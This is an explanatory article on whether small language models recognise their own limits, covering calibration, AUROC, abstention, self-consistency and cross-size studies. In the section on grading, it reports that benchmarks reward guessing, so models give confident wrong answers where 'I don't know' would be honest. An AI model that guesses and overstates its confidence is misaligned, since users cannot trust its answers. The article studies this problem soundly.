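# Do smaller language models know when a task is beyond them?

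## What it means for a model to know its limits

A language model is a program that predicts text, used to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Small models are cheap and fast and can run on a laptop or phone without sending data elsewhere, but they make more mistakes than large ones. How much that matters depends partly on whether the model gives a usable sign that a task is beyond it. If a model fails four times in ten but its failures are identifiable, a user can discard those answers or send the questions to a stronger model or a person. If the failures look just like the successes, somebody has to check every answer.

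Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave two models the description of a task in a computer's command line and asked each for the probability that it would succeed. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GLM-5.2, a frontier model with 744 billion, both predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 then completed the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was more accurate on another task in the study, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. A single task therefore shows very little about whether a model knows its limits, and any claim about that needs many tasks and a way of scoring the forecasts.

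Researchers can test whether a model knows its limits without deciding whether a program can have self-knowledge. They can check whether the model's confidence is lower on the tasks it goes on to fail, whether it declines those tasks (abstention), and whether it passes them to a stronger model or a person (deferral). These checks can give different results, since a model may assign a low probability to an answer and still give it. Confidence is the more basic measure, because a developer with a good confidence score can add abstention and deferral by setting a threshold. One common design is the cascade, in which a small model answers first and its low-confidence cases go to a larger one.

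### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. With a finite number of answers nobody can check this at every value of $p$. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

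$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. On the command-line task above, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 88 percentage points and GLM-5.2 by about 7.

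Discrimination is a different virtue. It measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers are. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how likely it is that the right one has the higher confidence. With ties counting half,

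$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence on the right answer and $c^{-}$ on the wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC over ECE for exactly this indifference to scale, because the numbers that models write out are often badly scaled and can still rank the answers usefully.

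What a user finally cares about is what happens once there is a threshold. Selective prediction means answering only when confidence $c_i$ reaches some value $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions that the model then answers, and risk is the error rate among those:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } c_i \ge \tau}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}.$$

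Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage and, if confidence tracks accuracy, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured this trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, using an image classifier that was right on about 93.5% of pictures in a standard ten-category test. With a threshold chosen to keep the error rate below 1%, it still answered 78.6% of a held-out set and got 0.9% of those answers wrong.

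A made-up example shows how far apart calibration and discrimination can lie. Two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A attaches 60% to every answer. Model B attaches 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0, but every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, with ten equal bins, the right answers fall in one bin and the wrong answers in another, and

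$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |1 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0 - 0.85| = 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.37.$$

Its AUROC is 1, since every right answer outranks every wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 91% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 31 points |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest attainable risk | 40%, at full coverage | 0%, at 60% coverage |

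Only Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 90% accepts its 60 right answers and rejects all 40 wrong ones, while any threshold on Model A accepts all of its answers or none. Yet Model A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. ECE also depends on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers land in one bin and its ECE drops to 0.31.

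Model B's fault is also easy to repair. As long as higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, a developer can replace each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. This mapping is strictly increasing, so it keeps the answers in the same order. Every threshold on the new scale therefore lets through the same answers as some threshold on the old one, and the AUROC and the attainable pairs of coverage and risk stay the same.

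A function that maps Model B's confidence of 95% to 99.9% and 85% to 0.1% reduces its ECE to 0.001. No similar function can help Model A, because its confidence is the same every time and would always be mapped to the same value.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that calibration in general supplies "semantics, not discrimination". It makes a model's stated confidence match how often the model is right, but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. That match is useful to a person who reads "90%" beside a single answer, and to a developer who wants to set a confidence threshold from a tolerable error rate. But calibration requires a set of questions with known answers, and Shen warns that it holds only for the task those questions came from.

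Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, divides the log-odds of the confidence by a positive constant $T$. Since this never moves a score from above 50% to below it, temperature scaling can't calibrate a model whose accuracy falls below 50% while its confidence doesn't, which is common among the smallest models. Platt scaling, another common method, computes $\sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + b)$ from the original confidence $c$. The shift $b$ removes this limit, and the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

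### Where the confidence comes from

There are several ways to get a confidence score out of a language model, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

A model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer $y = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ to a question $x$ is the product of these, or in logarithms

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x).$$

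Dividing by $T$ keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But the same answer can be phrased in many ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split among them. A low score can therefore reflect uncertainty only about wording. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter.

P(True) turns an open question into a choice of that kind. The model answers, and a new prompt then shows it the question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compute the score from the probabilities of the two letters:

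$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}.$$

Both methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Stated confidence needs only text, because the prompt asks the model to write a number. But these numbers are coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. This leaves most ECE bins nearly empty and makes thresholds less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from Google, gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Since no threshold can be stricter than 100, no setting brings its error rate on those datasets below about 21%.

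Agreement between samples ignores what the model reports about itself. The developer puts the same question $K$ times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ that match the most common answer $\hat{a}$:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

For free text, where two answers seldom match word for word, semantic entropy is a similar measure. It groups the answers by meaning and computes $-\sum_g p_g \log p_g$ over the groups, where $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. Sampling $K$ answers takes $K$ times as much compute as generating one, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

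The choice among these methods can matter a lot. Del and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and got an average AUROC of 0.71 when they used the confidence a model stated in a single sample. When they took two samples and averaged stated confidence with agreement, the AUROC was 0.84. Kapikiran and colleagues ran nine scoring methods on the same 3-billion-parameter model and questions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. A study may therefore find that small models judge themselves poorly only because it used a method that suits them badly.

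A model can also be asked for its confidence at different stages of a task. Prospective confidence is its estimate before it starts, when it has only the task description. This estimate is made with the least information but is the most useful for saving effort, because a developer needs it to decide whether to start at all. During the work, an agent (a model that acts in steps, for instance by running commands) could use error messages and test results to revise its estimate or stop. Afterwards, the model can inspect the finished answer. Judging whether an answer or finished piece of work is correct is called verification, and P(True) is verification of the model's own answer. A model can be good at one of these judgments and poor at another.

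### What counts as small

Suvarna and colleagues call a model small if it can run on a consumer device fast enough for a single user, which in 2026 means fewer than about 10 billion parameters. A commercial vendor's cheapest tier also counts as small for many purposes, though vendors rarely publish its size. Some designs are harder to classify. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, stores 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so it needs as much computation as a small model and as much memory as a medium one.

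To test whether size causes a difference in self-knowledge, one would ideally compare models that differ only in size. Models from different families also differ in their training data, in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and often in how that training rewarded confident language. Such differences can appear to have a large effect even between models of equal size. Suvarna and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version with extra training on command-line tasks, and measured overconfidence of 38 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Most of that gap comes from accuracy. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate (42% and 55%) gives average forecasts of about 80% and 77%, so the extra training raised the success rate but barely changed the forecasts.

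Kapikiran and colleagues chose four open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, from four different makers so that their result would not depend on one model family. That is a fair reason, but it means any difference between two of the models could have several explanations. Shen instead compared sizes within families, including Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and used the same prompt for all models. This isolates the effect of size better, though not perfectly, because Shen's Llama family combines two models from release 3.2 with a larger one from release 3.1, and the training recipe may have changed between releases.

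### Kadavath and colleagues, 2022

Before large language models, Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of image classifiers and found that bigger networks made fewer errors but were worse calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of self-knowledge across language models of different sizes, and it found that calibration mostly improved with size.

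A team at Anthropic compared models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared an architecture and training setup, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of model size in the literature. All four were base models, trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

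The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not fix this. The finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes models will decline questions, because "none of the above" is the closest thing to declining on a multiple-choice test.

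The same paper introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical word problems and programming, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 50% and not very informative. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

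Two details complicate the comparison between model sizes. The small models' answers to the programming problems were nearly always wrong, so a small model could earn a good Brier score by rejecting every answer. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones, so a small model judging its own work has an easier task than a large model judging its own.

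For prospective confidence, the team trained the models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 and was very well calibrated.

The trivia-trained predictor did less well on other kinds of task. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Larger models did better on the unfamiliar tasks where the team compared sizes. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor, mostly because the predictor was underconfident. Training on four kinds of task, which didn't include the word problems, raised the AUROC on those problems to 0.75 but made the predictor overconfident instead.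 A developer who relied on the raw confidence score would have tended to underestimate the model's chance of success after the trivia training and overestimate it after the broader training.

It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects what the model itself knows and how much it reflects how hard a question is for anybody. To separate these, the team took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave slightly higher scores to the questions it could answer itself. One averaged 0.46 on its own questions and 0.41 on the other's, and the second averaged 0.48 and 0.41. The scores therefore reflect some self-knowledge and probably a good deal of general difficulty. If so, a separate program that rates how hard questions are might predict a small model's failures nearly as well as the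 small model does.

The study is also limited because the four models in its main experiments had not been trained on human preferences, as nearly all the small models people use today have. In a short side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions that had been, and found them badly miscalibrated. A single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three tests, but they caution that heavier preference training might distort confidence in ways that such an adjustment can't fix.

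## Why accuracy and self-knowledge can come apart

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were mostly better at judging their own answers, but this doesn't settle whether self-knowledge has to improve with size. A small model knows less, but it could still recognise what it doesn't know. There are serious arguments for and against expecting this. Whichever side is right, weaker models also tend to look more overconfident than stronger ones for a purely arithmetical reason.

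### Why a small model might know its limits

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits than for a more capable one. A small model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The post adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

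*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. It could be far smaller than any language model and still detect every question it can't answer, because the lookup would fail.

A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer, whether or not it has learned the fact, so a missing fact doesn't trigger an error as a failed lookup would. But those probabilities can still reflect that the fact is missing. If a model has learned what dates look like but nothing about a certain person's birthday, its best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so no date is much more likely than the others.

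The claim that calibration is cheap rests on a piece of mathematics in the same paper. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Kalai and colleagues compare how often the model would produce a text from that set, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$, with how often such texts occur in the training distribution, $p(\mathcal{A})$:

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|.$$

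If the two differ, multiplying the model's probabilities on $\mathcal{A}$ by a constant and renormalising would lower its training loss. Training on text therefore pushes any model that can make this adjustment towards $\delta = 0$, however little the model knows. Even a uniform distribution over all texts, which requires no knowledge of language, has $\delta = 0$.

This shows that calibration can be easy to achieve but also of little use. Suppose a small model gets 2% of Māori questions right and attaches a confidence of 2% to every answer. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is $0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.02$, both excellent, but its AUROC is 0.5, meaning its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. That hardly matters here, because a developer can just stop sending the model Māori questions. It matters a great deal for a model like the earlier Model A, which gets 60%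 of its questions right and attaches 60% to every answer. The Māori example is therefore a reason for optimism when a whole category of questions is out of reach, but less so for questions that a small model sometimes gets right, which are the ones a developer would want to use it for.

### When it pays to answer

A model can also show signs that it doesn't know an answer and still give one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement between them was a clear sign that it didn't know.

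Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by naming a random date. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used this kind of grading. Developers who choose training methods by such scores will tend to choose the ones that produce guessing.

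They propose telling the model what a mistake costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points for some stated threshold $t$. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this value is above 0. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$.

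At $t = 0.75$, a mistake loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the version later published in *Nature*.) With an 80% chance of being right, answering earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average. With a 70% chance, the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference whether the model answers. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case $t = 0$, where any chance of being right justifies answering.

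A small model can apply this rule as easily as a large one, since it takes one comparison. But the result depends on how accurate $p$ is. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% but is right 60% of the time will answer, and score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points per question on average. Strong models make this mistake too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four frontier models, stating the scoring each time, for the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

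That program wouldn't know its limits either, so a test of abstention has to check which questions a model declines. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, do this by asking for a best guess after every abstention. They then compute

$$J = \Pr(\text{abstain} \mid \text{guess wrong}) - \Pr(\text{abstain} \mid \text{guess right}).$$

A model that withholds exactly its wrong answers scores 1, and a model that declines every question scores 0. Giving no credit for declining everything is a sensible precaution with small models. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

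### Why judging may take the same knowledge

The pessimistic argument is that checking an answer often takes the skill needed to produce it. Somebody who can't multiply 17 by 24 can't easily tell that 418 is wrong. Some tasks have easier checks, such as substituting a solution back into an equation or running a program's tests, but for many factual questions the only check is to know the answer. If this holds for language models, the gaps in knowledge and skill that cause a small model's errors will also keep it from noticing them.

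The main theorem in both papers by Kalai and colleagues might seem to count against this. It concerns a sorting task, in which a model has to separate valid statements from plausible false ones. For a model trained only to predict text, they prove that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. A model that sorts badly must therefore also generate many errors, at least when false statements far outnumber valid ones and $\delta$ is small. The converse doesn't follow. A model may generate many errors and still sort well, which leaves room for a weak model with good self-knowledge.

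But the sorting task uses random falsehoods, whereas a model's own mistakes aren't random. For example, there are 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday, and the proof counts a model as accepting a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, so it accepts none of them. A model with a false belief might give one wrong date a probability of 90%. That model could reject nearly all random wrong dates and still accept the one it would give as its answer.

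### Detectable and undetectable ignorance

A model's ignorance is detectable when its probabilities are spread over several answers and repeated samples disagree. These signs don't reveal ignorance when a false belief or a faulty method keeps producing the same wrong answer.

The causes of error that Kalai and colleagues list can be roughly divided by whether they produce detectable ignorance. Facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, mostly do. False statements in the training data can instead teach a false belief, and a model unsuited to the task can repeat a faulty method. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1.

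Agreement between samples misses errors that a model makes consistently, because it depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Let $q(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$. As the number of samples grows, the share that match the most common answer approaches $\max_a q(a \mid x)$. Semantic entropy also depends only on $q$, once answers with the same meaning are grouped. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 95% of the time when asked for the capital of France, and "Sydney" 95% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If the remaining 5% is spread the same way for both questions, any measure that depends only on $q$ gives both answers the same confidence. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of $q$, but doesn't show which answer is correct.

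In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They recorded each model's answer with randomness switched off, then drew 15 more with it switched on. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing as the first. They tested how well several signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions.

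| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. A unanimous wrong answer has the highest confidence possible, so a right answer can tie with it but never beat it. If a share $s$ of the right answers is also unanimous, the AUROC is $s/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. (The few values slightly above 0.5 probably come from differences in sampling or in grouping answers by meaning.)

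The lower rows show that "undetectable" is too strong a word for measures that don't rely on agreement. P(True) is based on a new question to the model about its answer, and it sometimes catches an error that sampling misses. The model's internal activations contain more information, but a developer needs labelled answers to train a classifier on them. A second model helps because it tends to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

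Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger share of the small models' errors was therefore inconsistent, which is the type that can be detected. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers from small models are easier to recognise. This favours the optimistic argument, at least for factual questions. But small models could lose this advantage if their right answers are also inconsistent, because disagreement between answers would then no longer indicate an error.

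Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may make the remaining errors harder to detect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong answers were the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. The model made fewer errors but repeated them more often. Reasoning also reversed what the probability of the answer's tokens predicted in Qwen3-8B: a higher value predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

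### How lower accuracy creates overconfidence

Suvarna and colleagues' two 9-billion-parameter models differed by 13 points in accuracy but by only about 3 in average forecast. When confidence barely moves with accuracy, the less accurate model will look more overconfident almost automatically. Suppose that average confidence $c$ depends on accuracy $a$ in the same way for every model:

$$c = 0.6 + 0.3a.$$

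Overconfidence is then

$$c - a = 0.6 - 0.7a.$$

| Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | −0.03 |
| 70% | 81% | +0.11 |
| 50% | 75% | +0.25 |
| 30% | 69% | +0.39 |

A large model might get 90% of a set of questions right and a small model 30%. If the same formula, $c = \alpha + \beta a$, relates each model's average confidence $c$ to its accuracy $a$, the large model can look slightly underconfident and the small one very overconfident. Overconfidence is $c - a = \alpha - (1-\beta)a$, which rises as accuracy falls whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

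There is good reason to expect a $\beta$ below 1. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) cite psychology research showing that people, too, are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does. In their test, accuracy differed by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions, while stated confidence differed by 46.

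A model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without any overall bias. For example, a model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones might get 90% of the easy half right and 30% of the hard half, and always state 60% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole set, but it is overconfident by 30 points on the hard half and underconfident by 30 points on the easy half.

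Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that people who lack a skill have trouble recognising that they lack it. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that statistical regression predicts many of the same errors in self-assessment. Studies of language models also need to distinguish poor self-knowledge from this statistical effect.

The small model's overconfidence still badly misleads a user who sees 69% confidence and gets 30% accuracy, whatever the cause. But the arithmetic shows that a model can be more overconfident without being worse at judging itself. Like Model B earlier, the small model in the table could be badly overconfident and still give every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

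### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers who want to isolate self-knowledge should report AUROC alongside ECE and, where they can, compare models at similar accuracy. They can give the smaller model easier questions, so that both models are right about equally often, or look only at questions that both models get wrong. However, the easier questions may differ in other ways, and the questions that both models miss may be few and unusually hard.

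AUROC also has a problem, because a model's score depends on which questions it gets wrong. For example, ten of 100 questions might have a tempting wrong answer. A strong model misses only those ten, while a weak model misses those and 40 more that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Both models give 90% confidence to their right answers and to the ten tempting wrong ones, and the weak model gives 30% to the other 40.

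The strong model's right and wrong answers all tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The weak model's AUROC is higher, at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, but it is overconfident by 16 points, while the strong model's overconfidence is 0. The two models behave identically on the ten questions that both miss. A highly accurate model's AUROC is also less certain because it has few errors to average over.

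In Althoubi's study, reasoning made the 8-billion-parameter model more accurate, so only 25 mathematics problems had enough wrong answers to be included in the analysis with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off. To compare the two modes fairly, he repeated the analysis using only problems that qualified in both. The effect appeared in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems, and its median size barely changed, from 0.133 to 0.124.

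Another of his results did not hold up under such a check. Across eight models, taking the most common of eight answers on the mathematics set reduced errors by 24.9% without reasoning and 25.0% with it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points without reasoning and only 1.1 points with it because the models made far fewer errors when reasoning.

### What the two arguments predict

Both arguments are consistent with raw overconfidence rising as models get smaller, so finding that rise isn't enough to tell which argument is right. Their predictions differ once a developer has corrected the scale of the confidence scores and matched the models for accuracy.

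If a model needs little capacity to recognize its limits, size should make little difference to AUROC. Small models should be especially good at recognizing their limits on obscure facts and unfamiliar languages, where their wrong answers are scattered. When they fail to say "I don't know", the main cause should be training that rewards guessing. Stating a penalty for wrong answers, or a modest amount of further training, should be enough to make them decline the questions they would get wrong, rather than just decline more often.

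If judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, smaller models should have lower AUROC even at matched accuracy. The drop should be largest on questions with a tempting wrong answer and on tasks with many steps, where one faulty method can make every later step wrong. On such tasks, drawing more samples from the small model should help little, and adding a second model that makes different errors should help much more. A small model should also have trouble recognising errors in work it couldn't have done itself, unless the task comes with an easy check, such as a test it can run.

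## Confidence after answering, compared across model sizes

Two 2026 preprints tested models of different sizes on the same questions and used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their results seem to conflict. Shen asked eleven models to give a numerical confidence with each answer, and found that it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones in the smallest models and did only a little better in the largest. Kapikiran and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities in five models, and found that a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence separated them about as well as that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose size isn't public. A developer can't use a small model's confidence to decide which answers to keep if Shen's result is general, but it is about as useful as a large model's if Kapikiran's is.

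### Stated confidence from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Shen tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes and of Llama and Gemma 3 at three sizes each, all on one laptop. Each model answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Shen used another 200 questions from each set for calibration. The prompt asked for the letter of the answer and a confidence rating as a whole number from 0 to 100.

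Before running the models, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so always answering "A" would have scored 100%. A small model that tended to pick the first option would have received an inflated score. After Shen shuffled the options, always answering "A" scored 24.8%.

These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family, before any correction of the confidence scores:

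| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

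ECE falls steeply with size, but stated confidence hardly changes. Its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so on ARC it was at most 83% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% for the largest. For a model as overconfident as the smallest one, this upper limit is probably close to the true average. Confidence therefore rose by roughly 11 points while accuracy rose by 58, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.2 in the previous section's arithmetic. The larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy has risen closer to their confidence, which was already high in the smaller models. Their lower ECE doesn't show whether they are better at judging themselves.

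AUROC was low at every size in all three model families. Models below 2 billion parameters scored between 0.477 and 0.531, and the best result at any size was 0.655. Whether AUROC rose with size depended on the family and the test. On TruthfulQA, it rose with each increase in size for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama. Gemma 3 went from 0.489 at 1 billion parameters to 0.640 at 12 billion. On ARC, only Qwen2.5 showed a clear rise. Llama's AUROC was 0.531, 0.533 and 0.538 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although its accuracy rose from 26% to 76%. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

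Rewording the prompt weakens the effect of size further. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a new prompt on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, whose AUROCs had been 0.49, 0.52 and 0.63. With the new prompt, all three were between 0.54 and 0.58, so most of the largest model's advantage disappeared. Shen concludes that the overconfidence comes from the models rather than from one prompt, which seems right, since median confidence stayed at 90% to 95%. It is well established that stated confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones in all these models, but much less certain that it improves with size.

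### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling can never move a confidence from above one half to below it. Shen proves that this puts a floor under the ECE of the weakest models. Suppose a model's accuracy $a$ is below one half while the stated confidence on each of its $N$ answers is above it. Then every corrected confidence $\hat{c}_i$ is above one half, and so is their average. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE. Therefore

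$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{c}_i - a \;>\; \frac{1}{2} - a.$$

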